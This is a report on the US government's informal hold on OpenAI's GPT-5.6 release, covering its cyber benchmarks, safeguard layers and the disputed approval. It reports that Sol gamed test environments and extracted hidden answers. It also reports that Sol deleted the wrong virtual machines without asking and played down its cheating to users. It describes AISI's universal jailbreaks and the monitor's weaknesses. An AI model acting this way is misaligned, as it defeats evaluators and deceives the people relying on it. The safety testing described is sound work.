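OpenAI expected to add more companies to the preview the following week, including some international partners, and to make the models generally available "in the coming weeks". Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the launch, which fits the "couple of weeks" in Altman's memo. OpenAI also said the government knew of its plans for a broad launch and supported them unless the extra testing raised concerns, which left officials room to ask for more time.

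### Why OpenAI agreed, and what it objected to

OpenAI agreed mainly for the sake of speed. It called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" and said it would meanwhile help the administration develop the executive order's framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases". The executives stressed on Friday that this framework did not exist yet, which left OpenAI with a finished model and no established process to follow.

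OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position, and legally it was. But the company made the decision less than two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a competitor, and WIRED remarked that working with the government on a launch did not seem "all that voluntary" in this period. No source has said that officials threatened OpenAI with export controls, though they hardly needed to mention them. OpenAI had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing, as had Anthropic, and a company preparing to sell shares has strong reasons to avoid a public fight that could take its main product offline.

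The arrangement also had some benefit for OpenAI. The Next Web suggested that government involvement in a release offers political cover, because it is harder to blame the company alone if something goes wrong.

OpenAI objected to making the process permanent. It wrote that such a process keeps the best tools from the users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad who need them. Officials were also appealing to the interests of cyber defenders, and their approach does help those included in the preview. But most organisations with software to protect were not among the 20 included, and they gained nothing directly from it. This matters little if the preview lasts two weeks, but if every new model is limited to a few dozen large companies for months, smaller organisations will always be defending themselves with older tools.

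Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". In the memo to staff, he had called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model" and said OpenAI would work with officials and the rest of the industry on "a more sustainable approach".

The government can test a model without approving its customers. CAISI had tested unreleased models for almost two years without a say in who bought them. Officials need a say only if the risk depends on who uses the model and they know something about users that the developer doesn't. That is plausible, since intelligence agencies are better placed than a sales department to notice something like the suspected Chinese access to Mythos. But OpenAI had itself proposed the list of 20 American organisations, so it is hard to see what approving each one added,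 and officials have not explained it.

OpenAI was itself partly willing to release the model gradually. In the same announcement, it justified a "phased release" on the grounds that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It had previously released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security teams. According to Axios, the company knew it might have to stagger GPT-5.6 but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the number of customers to around 20.

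### Was it a month-long standoff?

These events lasted a month and involved some friction between OpenAI and the government, but the dates don't show a month-long standoff.

OpenAI had accepted the limit by the time Altman spoke to his staff on 24 June, before the public knew of the request, so this was not a standoff. Anthropic and the administration had come close to one on 12 June, before the legal order arrived. The nearest thing to a confrontation in the record of OpenAI's case is Lutnick's call. If Tom's Hardware's sources are right, Lutnick was warning Altman not to do something that Altman had already agreed not to do. Lutnick may have distrusted him, or Commerce may not yet have known what the two White House offices had arranged, which would be unsurprising given how many agencies were involved.

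There is little evidence of an earlier dispute. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI published a policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which asked for civilian oversight by CAISI. Trump had put the NSA in charge of evaluating the risks. This was a disagreement over which agency should do the work, not over GPT-5.6, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman still supported the order on social media. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, described "a series of negotiations in recent weeks" between AI executives and officials, including Altman's talk with Lutnick. The final terms were stricter than OpenAI had expected, but none of the anonymous sources quoted that week said that OpenAI had refused anything.

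Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman later called the talks a "collaborative back and forth". By then GPT-5.6 had launched and he would soon need the same officials' goodwill for another model, so his description warrants some caution. It still fits the evidence better than "standoff" does, because OpenAI accepted the request, although it did so under protest and said so publicly the same day.

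In the month before 26 June, OpenAI briefed officials and showed them the unreleased model. The limited preview ran from 26 June to 9 July, or 13 days. Nobody has published the date of the government's request, but Altman was already telling staff about it on 24 June, so at least 15 days passed between the request and general availability. It is harder to work out how much the government delayed the release, because OpenAI did not say when it would otherwise have launched, and it had expected to stagger the release to some extent anyway.

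## 26 June to 7 July 2026: what GPT-5.6 could do and how it was tested

Officials wanted GPT-5.6 held back because they thought it was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the public evidence on that comes from OpenAI, mainly its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report from the first day of the preview, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the revised version from 9 July. Several outside groups also tested Sol, the flagship model, before its general release, and OpenAI summarised their results in these reports.

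### Hacking ability

The comparison with Mythos is based on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known and already fixed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and must write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Graders check for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to making the program run any code the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw, and a capability counts if the model shows it in any of them. If one attempt demonstrates the first six capabilities and another adds a seventh, the model gets 7 out of 16 for that flaw.

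Sol averaged 73.5%, or 11.8 capabilities per flaw, and Mythos Preview averaged 74.2%, or 11.9. They performed about equally on this test, but OpenAI reported that Sol needed only about a third as much output. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so Sol's score doesn't mean that it fully exploited three quarters of the flaws.

ExploitGym is stricter. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it with OpenAI and other AI companies. It has 869 challenges, with 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw. It gets credit only if it builds a working exploit, uses it to fetch a secret string it has no permission to access, and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw.

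OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement, has the fullest set of scores:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% | 74.2% | 78% |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 15.1% | not given | not given |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% | not given | not given |
| Capture the flag | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% | not given | not given |

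Sol scored 33.7% on ExploitGym with six hours per challenge and 24.9% with two hours, the same limit under which GPT-5.5 scored 15.1%. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find and reproduce flaws in browser engines without a detailed description of them, and "capture the flag" is a set of hacking puzzles. OpenAI ran the cyber tests with reduced safeguards, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

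OpenAI published a Mythos score for only one of the tests in the table, so the public has just one benchmark for judging the government's argument. That test covers known flaws in a single piece of software, whereas Mythos had alarmed people by finding flaws nobody knew about. Officials may well have had better evidence that the two models were equals.

On three of the four tests, Luna, the cheapest model, did worse than GPT-5.5, which ChatGPT users already had. OpenAI rated Luna High for cyber capability, but it had given GPT-5.5 the same rating. If hacking skill was the reason for the limited preview, the scores are a reason to limit Sol and perhaps Terra, but hardly any reason to limit Luna.

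Outside testers disagreed about how far Sol had moved beyond GPT-5.5. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found it "on-par or slightly stronger". In one Irregular test, which asks models to find and exploit unknown flaws in products now on the market, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Neither solved any in the hardest group. Sol found serious flaws in widely used systems, including one that let read-only users of a database change and delete its data. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them, so the public could already buy some of the capability that worried officials.

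The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, found a bigger jump. It asked the models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Sol never finished on a second network with tighter security. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences if it already had access and someone had told it to attack. Ten attempts per model is not many, and AISI cautioned that its networks were smaller and simpler than real ones. Still, this result is probably the closest to what a bank or hospital would worry about, since many have weak defences.

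### Chromium, Firefox and the Critical rating

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It counts as Critical if it could, with no human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working exploits for them. It also counts as Critical if it could invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

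To test whether Sol was Critical, OpenAI ran it against real software with strong defences, including Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project Chrome is built on). Sol had the source code, a lot of computing power and tools that let it follow many leads at once for days. A crash counted only as a lead, and to get more credit Sol had to produce a result that a separate checking system could reproduce and confirm.

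Sol found real bugs, and in some cases it built exploitation primitives, the components of an exploit, such as a reliable way to read or alter memory that should be out of reach. With one flaw, GPT-5.5 had only crashed the program, while Sol gained some control over it. But Sol never built a complete working attack. It came up with leads easily, but OpenAI thought it was held back by poor judgment about which ones deserved more work.

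On this basis, OpenAI rated Sol High but not Critical. It gave Terra and Luna the same rating, reasoning that the two weaker models could not be Critical if Sol was not.

The definitions support that rating, although the threshold for Critical is very high. A model that could break into one major browser unaided would be alarming, but it might still not qualify, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems. A failed attempt is also weak evidence of inability. OpenAI acknowledged that tests like these give a lower bound, and that more time or better tools might reveal greater capability. A model could also fail on purpose. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, checked for this by giving Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and its accuracy did not fall. That is some reassurance, though a question-and-answer test is very different from a search for browser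 flaws that lasts several days.

Events soon put the rating under strain. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable internal model, working together in a security test, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), whose author thought that benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to this level of ability. The internal model was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) never meant to release, so the break-in doesn't prove that Sol could have done it alone. (OpenAI has since given a model the Critical rating, GPT-6 Astra.)

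All three models were also rated High for biological and chemical risk, meaning they could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the likely launch version beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. None of the reported reasons for the government's request concerned biology, and the executive order's definition of a covered model doesn't include it.

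### METR's estimate: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

The framework's third category is AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up or take over AI research. OpenAI rated all three models below High in this category. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, tested Sol on software tasks but did not trust the results.

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a human would need, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, whether the model itself takes five minutes or all day. (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gets this wrong and reports METR's figures as the hours for which Sol worked.)

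Sol's cheating complicated the measurement. In some tasks it exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

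The last interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating left METR with no data at all on several of the long tasks, and the long tasks are the ones that pin down a high estimate. Nor do the other two methods give a neutral answer. Sol might have been able to solve a task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, so marking it as a failure can understate its ability. Marking it as a success gives Sol credit for engineering when what it showed was skill at breaking tests. (For anyone worried about hacking, that skill is not exactly irrelevant.)

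METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats. AISI's experience fits with that. In its cyber tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less often than GPT-5.5, which tried in 15%.

An agency that sets a numerical threshold, as the executive order told officials to do for cyber skills, will face the same problem. METR's high estimate for one model is more than 20 times its low estimate because of a scoring rule. Two careful testers could agree on what Sol did and still disagree about whether it met the threshold.

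METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not Critical for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is reasonable, but less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication, though METR reported that it had changed no conclusions as a result. It also warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked findings that relied on private information.

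Some of that private information concerned Sol's behaviour inside OpenAI. In one incident, a user let Sol delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working copies of code. Some unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI found that Sol took serious unwanted actions of this kind more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

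METR found this somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and passed it on, which makes it more likely that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed few such faults, since it might have learned to hide them. AISI already saw hints of such concealment in Sol. In a test that invited cheating, Sol often called its strategy cheating in its private reasoning, then played this down or left it out in its message to the user.

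### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

If someone asks Sol for help breaking into a company's network, the first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones. Its policy allows security lessons, debugging and human-led searches for flaws, but forbids malware and long automated attacks on other people's live systems. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of the model without its other protections, Sol held up about as well as GPT-5.5. Because Sol was better at hacking but its refusals were not much harder to get around, the added safety had to come from those other protections.

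A fast classifier scans every conversation for cyber and biology topics. Sol and Terra also have a new kind, which OpenAI calls an activation classifier. It looks for warning patterns in the model's internal calculations while the model writes, and can pause an answer partway through. Luna doesn't have an activation classifier.

A larger reasoning model then reads the flagged conversation and decides whether the answer may continue. OpenAI argues that this is better than letting classifiers decide alone, because defenders often ask for the same things as attackers and the larger model can consider context. OpenAI can also update this model quickly when a new attack appears. The review delays users and wrongly blocks some of their work.

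On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the preview version of this monitoring caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 81.6% of the cyber cases, so it missed about 18% of the cyber cases. OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, all of which have to get past the monitor. If each exchange had an independent 18% chance, the chance of getting even ten in a row through would be about one in 28 million. But the chances are not independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without fresh effort each time. An attacker who gets through once with such a jailbreak may be able to keep getting through.

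Repeated warnings can lead OpenAI to review the whole account, usually automatically and sometimes by hand. It may then watch the account more closely, restrict it or ban it. This catches people who spread a project over many harmless-looking chats.

The last layer makes access depend on who the user is. Security professionals who prove their identity can join a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens some of the blocks for defensive work. Members are still monitored, and the most dangerous kinds of help stay blocked. A similar programme exists for biology laboratories. So OpenAI already had a way to keep risky abilities from unverified users while selling the model to everybody. The government's request covered the whole model, so companies outside the preview could not use Sol even for harmless tasks such as writing spreadsheet formulas.

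### Attempts to break the safeguards

Because universal jailbreaks matter so much, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for them with automated red-teaming, in which computers generate attacks on the safeguards and keep improving the ones that work. That is about as much computing as a thousand Nvidia A100 chips, or the equivalent, would do in a month.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak did not make the model less capable. With blocking on, the attacker at first solved 10%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero, but only for that attack.

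People had more success. AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and reported the weaknesses it found so that OpenAI could fix them. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as searching for flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to close the specific holes before the launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

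AISI's testers could read the reviewing model's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policy and saw at once which messages the classifiers had flagged. A criminal would have none of these advantages and would need longer. Even so, this is the most worrying result in either report. OpenAI published it on 9 July, the day the models went to the public. The earlier preview report included the jailbreak whose success rate fell to zero, but not this result.

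Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before the launch.

### CAISI's tests

Much less is public about the government's own testing. The only account comes from one unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop*, published on 7 July. The source said that CAISI did the testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. A White House official told Axios that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

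Nobody has published the tests CAISI ran or Sol's scores on them. There is no public pass mark, and it isn't clear that one existed. It is also not known whether CAISI had a version with weakened safeguards, or whether the NSA took part. OpenAI has not disclosed whether officials asked it to change anything. Its two reports give results from AISI, METR, Irregular, SecureBio and Apollo, but neither includes CAISI results among its cyber or safeguard tests.

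CAISI does not appear to have published anything on GPT-5.6 since. It does publish assessments of Chinese models. On 8 July, the day before OpenAI's launch, it completed one of GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

There are decent reasons for treating an American company's model differently. CAISI gets the unreleased model under an agreement that protects trade secrets, while anyone can test a model that can be downloaded, and a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers. But AISI also had early access and found weaknesses, and OpenAI published a summary of AISI's findings that didn't show attackers how to exploit them. CAISI could have agreed to something similar. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's testers found the same jailbreaks as AISI,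 found something worse, or didn't look.

A delay can also give defenders only a little time. AISI estimated in July that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, then the strongest downloadable model for hacking, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. A two-week preview gives defenders a small part of that time. Once a downloadable model reaches Sol's level, limiting Sol to approved customers will not keep that level of capability from anyone.

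### What changed before the launch

If CAISI asked for changes, they might show up as differences between the two reports. Both reports describe the same layers and give the same figure of 700,000 GPU-hours, although OpenAI had promised to keep testing during the preview. The monitoring scores barely changed, with the cyber score falling from 81.6% to 80.6%.

OpenAI became stricter, or at least began to describe itself that way. In the second report it wrote that it was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Those models don't include the preview version, so the figure doesn't mean that blocking rose tenfold in two weeks. OpenAI admitted that the measures could hinder harmless work, and it let ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It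 also announced further limits on access for "high-risk entities" and in high-risk countries. Individuals in the trusted programme would need hardware security keys by 1 September to keep access to the most capable cyber models.

In June OpenAI hoped that feedback from the preview would help it reduce unnecessary blocks. By July it acknowledged that the safeguards could create friction and promised to keep reducing it. AISI's jailbreaks would be enough to explain OpenAI's caution. Pressure from officials could also explain it, especially the limits on risky countries, given Washington's worries about Chinese access to Mythos. But no source has connected any of these changes to CAISI.

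## 7 to 9 July 2026: the reported approval, the White House denial and the launch

Axios reported on Tuesday 7 July, 11 days after the limited preview began, that the Trump administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Its source was one unnamed person "familiar with the situation", who also described the testing at CAISI. Axios did not say which official had made the decision or how OpenAI had heard about it.

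Late that evening OpenAI announced on X that the models would "launch publicly this Thursday", adding, "We're expanding preview access globally now." AFP noted, in Oman Observer's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026), that the company gave no further details. It is therefore unclear which foreign customers got the models in the last two days of the preview, or whether officials were still looking at names. Altman wrote his own post: "GPT-5.6 Sol launches Thursday! Happy building." (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* dates both posts to Wednesday, but Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) agrees with Axios that the company made its announcement on Tuesday evening.)

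The White House did not initially answer reporters' questions about the story. Apparently on Wednesday 8 July, Axios added a statement from a White House official, also unnamed, who disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, an approval or a clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said. The official added that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies", and cited the executive order's language against licensing and preclearance. Axios did not withdraw its report, which still opens with the green light and has a headline about the administration lifting "restrictions".

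OpenAI released the models on Thursday 9 July. In a television interview that morning, Julia Boorstin asked Altman what had happened in "that government approval process" (transcript in CNBC, 2026). Altman didn't object to the phrase and called the process "very productive". He said he had worked with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Cairncross. He also said it was OpenAI's "first time through it" and that he expected the next model to go more smoothly.

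Boorstin also asked whether OpenAI had needed to make changes. "Yes, of course," Altman replied. He said that when government testers found something, OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was a good one to have. He said the company had made "many changes" this way but did not describe any.

This is the best public evidence that federal testing altered the product, though it doesn't show which of the differences between OpenAI's June and July safety reports, if any, came from CAISI. It also suggests that the testing was a negotiation rather than a check against a fixed pass mark, since OpenAI could apparently persuade officials to drop some of their findings.

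### What went on sale

OpenAI released all three models to the public through ChatGPT, the Codex coding tool and the API, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026). Techzine reported that in ChatGPT, subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans could use Sol, while free users got Terra. OpenAI charges API customers by the token, a fragment of a word. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, Terra cost $2.50 and $15, and Luna cost $1 and $6.

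Sol also came with an "ultra" setting, which by default uses four AI agents to work on a task in parallel. On the same day, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers material from a user's connected apps and produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Axios reported that ChatGPT Work came first to the Mac and Windows apps, for users on every plan.

The model that officials had compared with Mythos went only to paying customers, but a subscription does little to verify who someone is. From that Thursday, OpenAI had to rely mainly on its classifiers, account reviews and identity checks for the riskiest uses. Two days earlier, it had also relied on a short list of known organisations.

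OpenAI made the models available to federal agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise on 10 July, a day after the public launch, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). That product was already authorised under FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP is a formal approval scheme for sales to the government, and it had no bearing on whether OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 to everyone else.

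### One source, many approvals

Most reports of an approval that week trace back to one person who spoke to Axios. As other outlets picked up the story, they changed its wording and the account of who gave the approval.

Within hours, Reuters, citing Axios, reported that the Commerce Department had approved the launch. Its 7 July item, *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (Nair, 2026), added that Reuters could not immediately verify the news. But the current version of the Axios story credits the approval to "the Trump administration" and mentions Commerce only as the home of CAISI, which did the testing, and as the department that restricted Anthropic. Axios may have first named Commerce and then changed its text, or Reuters may have confused the testing with the approval. Axios's note on the update mentions additions but no correction. By Wednesday, Reuters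 was also writing of "the Trump administration", in a report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

Other reports also named the Commerce Department but left out the caveats. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, wrote that Commerce "has signed off", under what she called a "new oversight regime". Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cited Axios for the claim that the White House had "cleared" the launch, which the White House official denied. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* went furthest, saying that OpenAI "had to submit" the models for approval, though no law or order required this. A reader of all these reports might think that several newsrooms had confirmed an approval by Commerce, but none of them had.

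There is some evidence from outside Axios. In a Bloomberg report from launch day, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, Smillie (2026) writes that OpenAI "said it received" a green light from "US government leadership". This is stronger evidence than an anonymous tip because OpenAI made the claim itself, although Smillie names no official and does not quote the company's full statement.

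A milder version appeared the same day in AInauten News' *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash* (2026), an automated summary of a Washington Post article. It reports OpenAI as saying that the government raised no objections to the launch. An automated summary is poor evidence of exact words, but the difference could matter. The White House could truthfully deny having given permission if officials only heard the plan and didn't object, whereas an official telling OpenAI to go ahead would amount to assent, even if the administration didn't call it that.

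PYMNTS may have used the most careful wording. Its headline described the White House as lifting a "restriction request", and the administration is known only to have made a request.

No letter, email, meeting minutes or other document recording GPT-5.6's approval is public, and no named official has claimed the decision. In Anthropic's case, Lutnick signed letters imposing, easing and withdrawing the controls, and reporters obtained copies or saw them. It isn't clear that one person made the GPT-5.6 decision. Altman named three senior officials from three parts of the government, and Lutnick had wanted all the relevant agencies to be satisfied.

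### Testing the denial

The White House official made three claims of unequal strength: that OpenAI needed no permission, that the administration granted none, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

OpenAI did not need permission to release GPT-5.6, because no official is known to have used a legal power to require it. The executive order did not rule out such a requirement. Its disclaimer covers only section 3, and Commerce had already used a different law to require a licence from Anthropic. Without something like Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI could lawfully have started selling its models at any time.

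The claim that officials granted no permission is harder to accept, because it conflicts with Axios's source and with what Bloomberg attributed to OpenAI. Altman had told his staff in June that the government was approving customers one by one. Lutnick had written on 30 June that his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was more natural there, because Fable 5 was under a real licence requirement. But officials evidently thought of themselves as approving models, at least until the White House had to reconcile the word with the president's order.

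The official's account of who decides is the weakest of the three, particularly on "scope", which was the whole subject of the June request. OpenAI replaced its planned launch with a release to about 20 customers because two White House offices asked it to, and it sent officials the customers' names. OpenAI still made the decision, but "entirely" is the wrong word because it was acting on a White House request.

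The launch date is only weak evidence that OpenAI was waiting for government approval. OpenAI announced the date within hours of the reported approval, as one would expect if it had been waiting. But its June plans already pointed to a launch about two weeks into the preview, which would have been 10 July, and the models came out on 9 July. OpenAI would therefore have launched at about the same time if it had kept to its June schedule and ignored the government.

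Better evidence of federal influence comes from the start of the preview. PYMNTS cites a Politico report of 25 June that OpenAI had not planned to restrict access to the general-use model and paused the rollout at the White House's request. Axios reported, slightly differently, that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but was surprised by how strict the terms were. In both accounts, the two-week schedule was a response to the government.

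Both sides also had reasons to prefer their own wording. Trump had signed an order disclaiming preclearance five weeks earlier, after a public fight among his own supporters, so admitting to an approval would have been embarrassing. It would also have made the government look partly responsible for whatever customers did with the model. OpenAI could use government approval to reassure business customers and future shareholders. These motives don't show that anyone was lying.

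### How both accounts can be true

If OpenAI had launched on Thursday 2 July, a week early, without hearing from the government, it would not have broken any law. But the Commerce Department could have sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received that same afternoon, and OpenAI might have had to take the models offline for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A rough calculation shows why waiting made sense. Launching a week early would have gained seven days of sales, while Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. If OpenAI expected a similar outage, and counted only days of sales, launching early was worse than waiting if the chance of a shutdown order exceeded 7 in 19, or about 37%. The real threshold was probably much lower, because a shutdown would also have disrupted customers who had just built the model into their work, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. No one has published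 OpenAI's own estimate of that risk, which may have been small because the company was on decent terms with the administration.

Waiting had a cost too. Some of OpenAI's rivals were releasing new models that week, including Musk's SpaceXAI, which opened Grok 4.5 to the public. Theo Browne, the chief executive of the chatbot company T3 Chat, wrote that after losing access to GPT-5.6 he "quickly started to go insane without it", as Axios reported. (He did not say whether the federal limit was the reason.)

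On this reading, OpenAI didn't legally need permission, as the White House said, but it had been waiting for a signal and got one, as Axios reported. The company chose to wait for the government's assent because launching without it might have hurt the company more than a short delay would. This could be true without anybody having made a threat, and there is no report that anybody did. It also fits Altman's remarks on launch day, when he talked about the approval process as something OpenAI would go through again with its next model.

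This reading doesn't support every word of the denial. If Bloomberg's account of what OpenAI said is accurate, someone in government did give approval, and the statement that no permission was "granted" is true only if permission means a formal legal act. The record also doesn't show what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused, which it never did. They might have done nothing. Their response would have been better evidence of how voluntary the arrangement was than any of the statements.

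### The order's framework did not yet exist

The voluntary testing framework in the executive order was not yet in place when GPT-5.6 launched. AFP reported on 8 July that the government was still drawing up the criteria for which models the order would cover. On 4 August, 26 days after GPT-5.6 went on sale, the White House went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless called GPT-5.6 "the first big test of that framework" on launch day, and other reports left a similar impression by explaining the order and the hold side by side.

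There is also no record that the director of the NSA designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model. The tests are classified, so a secret designation is conceivable, but it is unlikely because the agencies had not finished setting the threshold.

The GPT-5.6 arrangement also differed from the order's design at several points:

| | Section 3 of the order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Those above a classified threshold for hacking skill | All three, including the cheapest |
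| Lead agency | The NSA, whose director makes the determination | CAISI did the reported testing |
| Government's turn | Up to 30 days, before any partner has the model | Demonstrations from early June, with testing continuing during the preview |
| Partners | Chosen together, partly to protect critical infrastructure | About 20 organisations that OpenAI proposed and never named |

The government went beyond the order's framework when it used an access list to hold back a general commercial product, with no stated threshold and before the scheme's safeguards for developers were in place. Quartz (2026) came closer to this in its launch-day report, which said the hold "went beyond" the framework, but it gave the government-curated access list as the reason. A shared list is part of the order's design, because the order provides for developers and officials to choose trusted partners together.

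Axios reported in June that, before GPT-5.6, the government had never pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a model's launch. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the Commerce Department stepped in. Because OpenAI had promised to help design the framework, the GPT-5.6 preview was also something like a trial run for it, although its rules had not yet been written.

### The informal-licensing argument

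Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration who now often criticises it, thinks the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime for AI since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan quote both in their report on the June request.

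Iwry had made his comment to Fortune before that report, and it fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Commerce did repurpose a legal authority when it applied export law to chatbot access, but no official used any authority with OpenAI. Ball's complaint covers both cases because it is about the lack of rules, and a bare request has even fewer rules than a licence requirement.

The argument is that, in practice, OpenAI faced most of what makes a licence effective. A business that needs a licence has to ask an official before it sells something, the official can refuse, and the business is penalised if it sells anyway. OpenAI went to officials before its wide launch, and they had a say over its customers. Nobody announced a penalty for launching without going to officials, but Commerce had just imposed one on a competitor and had kept the right to do so again.

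OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline for an answer and nowhere to appeal. By contrast, a drug company that wants to sell a new medicine can read the legal standard it has to meet, and if the Food and Drug Administration turns it down, it gets reasons and can ask for a hearing and go to court. A formal licensing law of the kind Trump's order disclaims would have given OpenAI more rights.

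The lack of criteria matters most to companies less well connected than OpenAI. A start-up whose new model was somewhat better at hacking than GPT-5.5 couldn't look up whether officials would want to see the model, which office to call, or how much time to allow. Altman could take those questions to three of the most senior officials in Washington. The start-up would have to guess, and might learn that it had guessed wrong when officials sent it a letter.

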